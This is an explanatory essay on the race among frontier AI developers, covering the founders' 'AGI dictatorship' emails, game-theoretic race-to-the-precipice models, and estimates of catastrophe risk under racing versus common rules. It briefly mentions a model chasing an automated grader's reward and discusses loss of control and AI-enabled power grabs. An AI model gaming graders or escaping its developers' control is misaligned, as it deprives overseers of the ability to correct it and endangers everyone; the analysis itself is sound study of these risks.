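# The race to build advanced AI and how its winner would use it

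## The question and the terms it uses

Several companies, and the states behind them, are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. Philosophers have worried for more than two decades about what follows if one competitor succeeds well before the rest, and some founders of the competing companies share the worry. In its simplest form, the worry is that one developer will get there first, and that its competence (whether it can control what it built) and its intentions (what it wants to do with it) will then determine whether the result is good for everyone else.

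Each part of the claim is open to doubt. The competitors might build advanced AI at almost the same time, a lead might be worth less than its holder hopes, and the several thousand people in a company may not share a single goal. Separating the parts at least makes it possible to look for evidence on each.

The AI that developers are racing to build goes by several names. The usual one is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, described in a court filing as AI that is generally smarter than humans and outperforms them at most economically valuable work. Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI", which *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone on a task for days or weeks. The hardware that trained it could then run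 millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world might slow them down. Those copies explain much of the interest in being first, because a developer that had them would own a workforce as well as a product and could use that workforce to build the next model.

### Race and equilibrium

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Frontier developers are in a race, in the strict sense, if arriving first is worth much more than arriving second and they can go faster by taking less care. Two newspapers with the same scoop are in such a race, because the first to publish gets the readers and skipping the phone call that would confirm the story saves an hour. Two restaurants on one street compete but are not in a race, because the one that opened second can still fill its tables.

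An EA Forum encyclopedia entry on AI races attributes their "winner-take-all" structure to feedback loops that magnify an early advantage, perhaps until the leader has a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of the temptation to trade safety for speed. The entry also includes the objection that leaders who describe AI as a winner-take-all contest may make cooperation harder and conflict more likely.

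The idea of a Nash equilibrium, from game theory, can explain why sensible people would keep running a race they all dislike. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each competitor, such that no competitor can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two neighbouring shops are each deciding whether to open on Sundays. The invented figures below give one shop's weekly takings after it has paid its Sunday staff.

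| | The other shop stays shut | The other shop opens |
|---|---|---|
| This shop stays shut | 600 | 500 |
| This shop opens | 650 | 550 |

Each shop earns 50 more by opening, whatever its neighbour does. Both therefore open and earn 550 each, although each would earn 600 if both stayed shut. Neither gains by closing alone, because its takings would fall to 500. This makes the outcome an equilibrium, which is stable but need not be good for anyone in it.

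The comparison with AI is imperfect because a careless AI developer may be among the victims of its own accident. This gives the developer a selfish reason to be careful, which a shopkeeper lacks because opening on Sunday doesn't risk a disaster.

A common rule is a limit on speed that binds every competitor. A law against Sunday trading, for example, would free two rival shops from having to open because the other does. Pacing, a broader idea, means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. A developer can also do this alone, but would then fall behind. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood of August 2026 to a yellow flag in Formula One, when every driver slows down behind a safety car and nobody may overtake. He added that the comparison fails on the important point, because the AI companies had no formal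 agreement to slow down.

### Control and use

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. This is difficult because a system can meet the goal it was given without doing what was wanted, like an employee who is told to reduce the number of complaints and unplugs the complaints line. Some users report mild versions of this problem in current models. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's newest flagship brilliant at hard problems, but poor at working out what the user wanted and inclined to chase whatever an automated grader would reward. This is one reviewer's judgement rather than a measurement.

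Loss of control is worse than misalignment because the AI acts against its developers' aims and they also cannot correct or stop it. A driver can correct a car that pulls to the left, but loses control if the steering and brakes both fail on a hill. Competence is the winner's ability to avoid losing control of its AI. It is partly technical and partly organisational, since a company can know how to test a model properly and still skip the test in a busy week.

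An aligned AI does what its developers intend, even if they intend harm. Intentions are what those in control would try to do with the AI, given their values and the checks on them. Beneficial use leaves people in general better off and able to correct mistakes later. Destructive use is deliberate use to kill, subjugate or permanently exclude others. It includes power grabs, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize illegitimate control over a state or the world.

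Suppose a woman gives her nephew legal authority over her affairs. He is using that power beneficially if he pays her bills, shows the accounts to the rest of the family and steps aside when a court tells him to, and destructively if he empties her savings and bars her other relatives from the house. But he might also be honest, decide that she would be happier in a home by the sea, and sell her house in a way that nobody can undo. He meant well and she is fed and safe, but she has lost a life she would have preferred.

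### Three bad outcomes

Discussions of AI risk often fail to distinguish three outcomes. The first is an accident, chiefly loss of control, in which nobody gets what they intended. The second is deliberate destruction by an owner whose AI works as intended. The third is a mediocre future, in which a well-meaning winner keeps control but imposes its own idea of a good world and prevents better ones that other people would have chosen or discovered.

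The distinction matters because a measure that helps prevent one of these outcomes can do nothing about another, or make it more likely. Better alignment research lowers the chance of an accident, but it also gives a would-be tyrant a more obedient tool. Giving the technology to kind people reduces the danger of destructive use but does little to prevent accidents, because good intentions do not fix technical faults. Even a skilled and kind group could bring about the mediocre future, which arises because nobody outside the group can block its decisions. Checks on the winner are the natural remedy for that, and they also help prevent destructive use.

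The outcomes also differ in who ought to fear them. An accident could kill the winner along with everyone else, so every competitor has some reason to prevent it. A tyrant expects to benefit from destructive use. The people who bring about a mediocre future might never notice that anything had gone wrong, so it is the hardest of the three outcomes to argue anyone out of.

### Where the worry came from

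Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had described most of these ideas before any company was racing to build advanced AI. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* listed a badly programmed superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds) among the ways humanity might die out. A separate entry covered a repressive world government, which a small group might form if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide readership, including the businessmen Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Musk recommended it publicly that August, and Altman, then head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, praised it on his blog early in 2015.

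On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first, according to the forum compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Google owned DeepMind, the London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis. A month later, in an email quoted by PC Gamer, Altman proposed building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment". He thought the safest future was one with widely distributed power. At a dinner that July, according to OpenAI's court filing, the future founders discussed whether a new project could become and stay competitive with DeepMind. They launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in December. According to Fortune (2025), the plan was to keep DeepMind from reaching AGI first and to give the technology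 away so that no single company would control it.

The openness had limits from the start. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the research lead, proposed that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. Musk still feared DeepMind. He wrote that year that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, and referred to its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", in an email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

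The phrase "AGI dictatorship" dates from 2017, two years after the founding. By then the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and initial control of the board. On 20 September Sutskever wrote to him and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, in an exchange that OpenAI (2024) later published in full on its website. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". He agreed with Musk that their rival Hassabis could create one. He argued that, for the same reason, the founders should not build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

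Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI, and a week earlier he had outlined a larger board on which he would soon have only about a quarter of the influence. Sutskever and Brockman answered that he might still keep absolute control when the time came, despite his current intentions. If intentions can change once power is within reach, any winner's promises, even sincere ones, are weaker evidence of how it would use advanced AI than the arrangements that would hold it to those promises.

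Four months later Brockman made the argument about accidents. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote to Musk, adding that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race that stayed close until the end. By early 2018 the founders had put both parts of the claim, competence and intentions, in writing.

OpenAI chose and published many of these emails while fighting Musk's lawsuit, and the selection favors its side. The emails are good evidence of what the founders told one another but weaker evidence of their motives, because people who need a rich partner's money have a strong reason to emphasize the enemy he already fears. The court did not resolve the dispute either. DW reported that the judge dismissed Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late.

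The attempt to prevent a bad winner also added competitors to the race. OpenAI entered as the alternative to DeepMind. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023.

### The contenders in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI lead at the end of November 2026, with Google close behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is the highest-scoring model from any other developer, at 60, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The two leaders tie at 62 when Fable 5.2 runs one step below its maximum effort, as thezvi noted. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier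 Scoreboard*, also reported a tie, at about 174, on the capabilities index of the research institute Epoch AI. By Epoch AI's count, the top score on that index rises by about 14 points a year, so a one-point lead equals less than four weeks of progress. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of commercially valuable work. The wider field includes Meta, Musk's company (now SpaceXAI) and the Chinese developers Moonshot, Z.AI and Alibaba. Rankings change quickly, and in early September Artificial Analysis (2026) had Google seventh, behind Moonshot and Z.AI.

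No lead has lasted long. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead in revenue is also unsteady. According to Mint's *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was nearly triple Anthropic's, but forecasts for 2026 put Anthropic well ahead, at $53 billion to OpenAI's $35 billion. The two firms count their sales differently, however.

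None of these leaders is a winner in the sense the claim requires. A winner is the developer, or the group controlling it, that first obtains AI *far* more capable than its rivals' AI, and these leaders are ahead by only a few points on an index. The best models also fall short of the advanced AI that developers are racing to build. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six of them on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* observed in October that none of the four American labs it compared had defined "winning" in any filing, and that a benchmark lead, revenue and wide distribution are different things.

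### The chain of questions

The claim therefore raises four questions, each of which matters only if the earlier answers don't rule it out. Who wins, if anyone does? Does the winner gain a few good years of business, or power over every rival? Does the winner keep control of its AI? If so, how does the winner use it?

The answers depend on one another. A developer that won by skipping safety tests is less likely to keep control of its AI than one that won with time to spare. Its willingness to risk other people's lives is also evidence about its intentions. The greater the advantage from winning, the harder developers will compete, and the fewer people will be able to stop the winner from using its AI as it likes.

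## Why competing developers cut safety: the basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013) gives the best-known explanation of why careful developers might become careless. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published it two years before OpenAI was founded. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked how much safety a team would give up to finish first, given that an accident would ruin the winner along with everyone else. Several later models extend theirs or dispute its assumptions.

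### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which represents its talent, money and other resources. Each also chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then uses its AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference because their AI never runs.

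A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the amount by which a rival's safe win is worse than one's own. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) that an enmity of 0.4 means losing to a rival is 40% as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors left out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

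### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable the other is. In this invented example, their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the lead is 0.2, and enmity is 0.5.

If both teams choose complete safety, the leader wins and the trailing team gets 0.5. The trailing team can do better by cutting its safety to 0.79, which puts it just in front with a 79% chance of a safe win worth 1. The leader then cuts its own safety to 0.98 and is ahead again. The trailing team drops to 0.77, and both teams keep making small cuts, although neither wants a disaster and no single cut looks reckless.

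The cuts stop when the trailing team no longer gains by overtaking. To win, it must choose a safety level below the leader's by more than the lead. If the leader's safety is *s*, the most that the trailing team can get from winning is therefore just under *s* − lead. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. The two are equal when

*s* − lead = (1 − *e*) × *s*

and solving for *s* gives

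*s* = lead ÷ *e*.

If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader takes full precautions. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

By that point the trailing team has cut its own safety to 0.2. It gets half of 0.4, or 0.2, from the leader's victory, and would get slightly less than 0.2 if it cut safety further to win. The leader would also like to be more careful, but if it added precautions, it would lose to a team taking even fewer. This is a Nash equilibrium, like the one that keeps both shops open on Sundays, but with a much worse result.

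### The average danger

The outcome of a single race depends on the size of the lead. To find an average across races, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), equally likely.

When μ is 1, two teams' capabilities differ by 1/3 on average. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so average safety is also 1/3 and the average risk of disaster is about 67%. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety can be twice its lead. The lead is at least 0.5 in a quarter of races, which is enough for complete safety, and the average risk falls to about 42%.

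These percentages assume that μ is 1, which means that going from no precautions to complete safety sets a team back by the full gap between the most and least capable possible teams. Nobody has measured that setback for AI, so the percentages should not be read as forecasts. The model is more useful for showing whether the risk rises or falls when something about the race changes.

One such change is to μ, the weight of skill against risk-taking. If μ doubles to 2, differences in skill decide more races, so the risk for two teams at an enmity of 1 drops from 67% to 42%. If μ halves to 0.5, the risk rises to 83%. When μ is near zero, the teams hardly differ in skill, and the only equilibrium is for them to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the technology largely determined μ. Their best suggestion was to steer research towards approaches in which cutting corners gains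 a team little.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. Going from two teams to five shrinks the average gap between the best and second-best teams from a third to a sixth. When every team's capabilities are public and enmity is 1, this raises the risk from 67% to 83%.

### Whether ignorance is safer

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams generally cut safety less when they know less about each other. They compared races in which every team knows all the teams' capabilities, each team knows only its own, or no team knows any, including its own. They thought the last case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

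The report's formulas give the following average risks of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Teams that know nothing all choose the same safety level and have equal chances of winning. If one of two teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also adds risk in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway. With *n* teams, the gain and the added risk balance at *s* = μ ÷ (*n* × *e*), capped at 1, which is complete safety. With μ at 1, two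 teams choose a safety level of 0.5 at an enmity of 1, and complete safety at an enmity of 0.5.

When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. With two teams, each chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1 + *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, a strong team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6, while a weak one with a capability of 0.3 chooses 0.2. The stronger team always wins, so the danger is greatest when both are weak. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes instead from close races, however strong the teams are.

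This difference explains why the last two columns of the table change places. As μ grows, races between two weak teams become rare faster than close races do, so secrecy is safer when skill matters a lot. The difference also creates an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. If capabilities are private and skill matters enough, extra teams *reduce* the danger, because at least one of them is likely to be strong. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, the formulas give a risk of 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

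Letting teams see each other's capabilities can reduce the risk. For two teams at an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, doing so lowers it from 56% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the danger increases the more the teams know, but this is too strong, as they acknowledged in the body of the paper.

#### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualified the finding further by adding luck. In the original model the team with the higher score wins for certain, even if it is ahead by a hair. In theirs, the probability that team 1 beats team 2 is

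exp(*m* × score 1) ÷ [exp(*m* × score 1) + exp(*m* × score 2)]

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 62% of the time if *m* is 5, 73% if it is 10 and 99% if it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the teams choose the safety levels derived above, so the 2013 model is the extreme case.

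More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety does more to raise the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In a simulation with two states, an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) was above about 6, and safer when it was below. States that can see a wide gap between them compete less, and when luck matters, even close rivals gain little by cutting safety. A weak state that cannot see its rival's capability keeps taking risks for longer. Part of the original finding still held: states that know nobody's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

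Emery-Xu and colleagues take examples from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American officials believed they were far behind and hurried to build more. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and the researchers argue that an honest count might have prevented the race. Sputnik, the first satellite, illustrates the opposite. Its launch was public and the gap was small, so the United States rushed to catch up and launched its own satellite four months later. These cases make the mechanism plausible but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to fit the argument and the danger in the missile race came more from the missiles themselves than from skipped precautions.

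How decisive the AI race is therefore matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results openly. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of what they had to do, and they spent accordingly.

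The leading AI developers of late 2026 publish scores on many of the same tests, and their scores are a few points apart. In the model, a gap this narrow is close to the worst case if the race is highly decisive, but less alarming if luck still matters a lot. The model can't be used to tell which condition holds, because nobody knows how to convert points on a capabilities index into its units.

Secrecy also does harm that a single-round model cannot capture. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms choosing their speed over time. This makes sense, because a developer can hardly match a slowdown that it cannot see.

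### Enmity as distrust

Two teams can have a great deal of "enmity" without any personal dislike. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that it can arise because two states are already rivals, or because the technology is so powerful that losing would threaten a state's security. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. But even bitter enemies are unlikely to take many safety risks to be first with a slightly better tank.

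How bad a team thinks losing an AI race would be depends heavily on what it thinks the winner would do. In the model, beliefs about a rival's intentions affect enmity. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival would use advanced AI destructively, with results as bad as a disaster. If the rival's safe victory would otherwise be worth 0.9 to the developer (an invented figure), its overall value is (1 − *p*) × 0.9, and enmity is 1 minus that value.

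If *p* is 10%, enmity is 0.19, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 can maintain complete safety. If *p* is 50%, enmity rises to 0.55, the same leader can maintain safety of only 0.36, and the risk of disaster is 64%. These probabilities are also invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. Suspicion is enough to create the danger, even if the rival's plans never changed and are entirely generous.

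Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity. If the teams' enmity differed in the two-team race with public capabilities, the trailing team's enmity would determine how safe the leader could be, because the trailing team decides how far to keep undercutting. A leader could have no enmity toward its competitor and still have to take a large risk because the competitor feared it. A frontrunner that wants room to be careful therefore has a selfish reason to convince others that its victory would be tolerable.

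OpenAI's founders had this kind of enmity towards DeepMind when they wrote about an "AGI dictatorship". Governments may have it too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The two-team model easily produces risks that high, since at an enmity of 1, any lead smaller than 0.9 leaves a risk above 10%.

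Distrust could also lead to more distrust, although enmity is fixed in the model. A developer that skips safety tests because it fears a rival looks to outsiders like one willing to risk other people's lives, which gives the rival more reason to fear it.

#### Sharing the prize

Armstrong and colleagues, who wrote that "friendly teams make friendly AIs," proposed building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Bova and colleagues studied a contractual remedy, the Windfall Clause, under which developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits they make from AI.

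Suppose the winner must give half the prize to good causes. In this invented example, developers value the whole prize at 1 if they keep it, 0.8 if it goes to good causes, 0.5 if a rival keeps it (an enmity of 0.5), and 0 if there is a disaster. Giving away half makes a safe win worth 0.9 to the winner and 0.65 to the loser. The loser now gets 72% as much as the winner, up from 50%, so the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. A developer with a lead of 0.2 can then raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.72, which cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to 28%.

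The promise may be hard to enforce. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner with transformative AI might have the power to disrupt the legal proceedings that would hold it to the agreement. The clause also works best on people who are competing for profit, because a rival's charitable donations will do little to reassure someone who expects that rival to become a dictator.

#### Fear of the disaster itself

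Fear of an accident can lower enmity, which is the ratio of what a team loses if a rival wins safely to what it loses in a disaster. Suppose a company values its own safe victory at 100, a rival's at 50 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is 50 out of 100, or 0.5. If its leaders become convinced that a disaster would kill their families, and so value it at −400, enmity falls to 50 out of 500, or 0.1, even though they like the rival no better.

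*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race to develop superintelligence or to pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of experts. Both states race if they are nearly level and rate the cost of catastrophe low, and both pause out of self-interest if they rate it high enough. Between these extremes, there are cases where each state would prefer that both paused but fears being the only one to stop, so the outcome depends on trust. In other cases, the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its thresholds depend on reducing safety to a choice between two levels.

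Not everyone agrees that the prospect of a terrible enough disaster would stop states from racing. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the harm that a disaster would do to all sides cancels out when a state decides whether to deploy, and the fear of being second drives the race. The disagreement is about whether a state thinks its own caution makes a disaster less likely. If it does, the size of the disaster is a reason for caution, but if it expects its rival to cause the same disaster anyway, it gains nothing by holding back.

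### How well the assumptions hold

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety once, and then the race is over. Real developers release new models every few months, watch each other and can respond to a rival's caution with their own. Race models that unfold over time leave more room for restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms race when the hazard is low but can hold back when it is high. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard's willingness to use a risky technology depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable it is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the worry about laggards. People who had fallen behind in a simple race game were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

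Because the model has only one round, it also leaves out reputation. A commenter in *A model of AI development*, a forum thread about the report, objected that skimping on safety saves a company money but also loses it customers, which is why carmakers fit air bags. Others replied that a ruthless organisation can protect its reputation by hiding accidents, as the Soviet Union tried to do after Chernobyl. Reputation seems most likely to help against small, visible failures that customers can punish, and less likely to prevent a disaster that happens once, after the race is won.

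A problem raised in the same discussion is that teams in the model know exactly how safe they are, which makes the model look too optimistic. A real company might put a separate team in charge of emergency switches and believe it had the risk under control, even though those switches would not stop a true AI. It could think it had chosen a safety level of 0.9 when the actual level was 0.4. The equilibrium includes only the risks that developers knowingly accept, and honest mistakes add to those risks.

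The original model also omits some of the danger by assuming a single winner whose AI is the only one that can cause harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues make safety depend on the loser's precautions too. Suppose that enmity is 1, neither side knows its own or its rival's capabilities, and each would choose a safety of 0.5 if only the winner's precautions counted. If both sides' precautions matter equally, each chooses 0.25 instead, and the risk rises from 50% to 75%. Each state's caution still slows it just as much, but now protects against only part of the danger. When states know their own capabilities, the loser is also likely to be the weaker and less careful one. AI developers deploy powerful models before any of them has won, so this version seems closer to the real race than the original.

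The model may be too pessimistic in assuming that safety and speed trade off one for one. If complete safety slowed a team only half as much, the trailing team would have to cut its precautions twice as far to make up the same ground, so the leader could maintain twice as much safety without being overtaken. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and the risk would fall from 60% to 20%. Research that makes precautions less of a drag on speed can therefore help even if developers don't trust each other. Some precautions may not put a developer at a disadvantage, because an assistant that does what its users mean is both better aligned and easier to sell. But months of extra testing delay a release, and those are the precautions a developer in a hurry is most tempted to skip.

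Finally, a safe win counts as a success in the model because it is good for the winner. That is enough to predict how teams behave, but it is little help in predicting how everyone else would fare. Disaster in the model means an accident, so the calculated risk of disaster is zero even if a tyrant wins with complete safety and then enslaves the losers.

For an outsider, the chance of a good outcome is the winner's safety multiplied by the chance that it would use a working AI well. Suppose the leading developer is a convincing liar. Its rivals trust it, so it can develop AI with complete safety, but there is only a 10% chance that it would use the AI well. If a decent but widely feared developer leads instead, suppose its safety is 0.4 and the chance of good use is 90%. On these invented figures, the outsider's chance of a good outcome is 10% with the liar and 36% with the decent developer,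 even though the liar's race has no risk of an accident. Lowering enmity always makes accidents less likely in the model, but judging whether a developer deserves trust requires evidence about its actual intentions, which the model does not include.

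## How much danger a race adds, and when it would stop

The 2013 model shows which changes make a race safer, but not how much of the danger comes from racing, since a developer with no rivals would also take some risks. Later models separate two forces that push competitors to hurry. One is the prize for arriving first. The other is what economists call an externality. A catastrophe would ruin everyone, but each developer counts only its own losses when it decides how fast to go. Factories that pollute a shared river have the same problem, even if they don't compete for customers.

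Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, put numbers on both forces in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a working paper from November 2026. The numbers describe a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the most important inputs, a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and a dangerous period of 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had chosen them by judgement. Gan also assumed how fast racing developers would go, then set the pull of the prize to whatever strength would produce that speed.

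### Compute, hazard and the value of a month

The dangerous period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Throughout it, each developer running at full speed uses 45% of its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to serve customers, 50% to make AI more capable and 5% to make it safer. Total compute doubles every six months, however developers divide it.

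Progress speeds up because better AI helps with AI research. At full speed, the first half of the gain in capability takes about 15 months and the second half only three. But extra compute has diminishing returns, since quadrupling it only doubles the pace. A developer that halves its research share therefore finishes in about 22 months, not 36.

Gan measures danger by the hazard rate, which is the chance per month that developers irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't already. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year this adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which makes the probability of catastrophe 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

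Some of the danger comes from using a powerful model, and it builds up every month. The rest comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with every advance in capability. A pause stops only the danger from new training. At full speed, the two dangers are equally large, and three quarters of the total comes in the last three months.

Safety research reduces both kinds. In the model, a year of it at the usual 5% of compute cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. Delay lets developers reach each stage knowing more about safety, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous models. The full-speed race has a cumulative hazard of 1.39, or 139 points of 0.01 each. When all the developers are racing, one more month of delay by all of them removes nearly 11 points through extra knowledge and adds about 2.6 through extra exposure.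 Gan calls the net reduction of 8.3 points the value of a month.

This value could be negative. If safety research taught developers nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure, and developers wouldn't slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's judgement of the chance of catastrophe if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, as Gan acknowledges in the companion paper.

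### What three racing developers do

Suppose one of three racing developers waits a month while the other two carry on. Its delay saves a third of the 8.3 points, or about 2.75. Each point saved is worth about 1% of what the developer expects to own at the end, so it gains about 2.75% by waiting. But it also loses 0.25% because its money arrives a month later, and another 2.5% because it becomes less likely to win the prize. These losses cancel the gain, so the developer has no reason to slow down. If all three waited, each would gain 8.3% and lose only 0.25%, because nobody's chance of winning the prize would change.

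The prize in this model is commercial leadership, worth half the industry's value at the end of the period, which is much less than a decisive strategic advantage. A developer that arrives a year before two level rivals wins it 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

Gan compared this race with a rule that sets the same research share for every developer, chosen to maximise their combined expected value. The table also includes two imaginary races, each with one of the two forces removed. The 37-month figure follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and Gan reports the other figures.

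| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They race, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

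Racing raises the chance of catastrophe in this scenario to 75%, which is 69 percentage points higher than under a common rule. Gan attributes the increase to the prize and to developers not counting all the hazard they create. The prize's share of the increase depends on which of these is removed first. Removing the prize first lowers the chance to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If developers first have to count all the hazard they create, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the prize then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The prize's share averages 65% across the two orders.

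The order matters because the effects of the forces multiply. A developer that ignores two thirds of the harm it causes will accept three times as much hazard for the same chance at the prize. Neither force alone is nearly enough to produce a race at 50%.

The gap depends heavily on the inputs. Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, partly because surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed race, however. With the 25% figure, a common rule lowers the chance to 3.8%, so racing adds 21 points, and the prize's average share of the blame falls to 44%. When the full-speed chance is below about 12%, the developers would race past 50% even without a prize, because the risk is too small to deter them.

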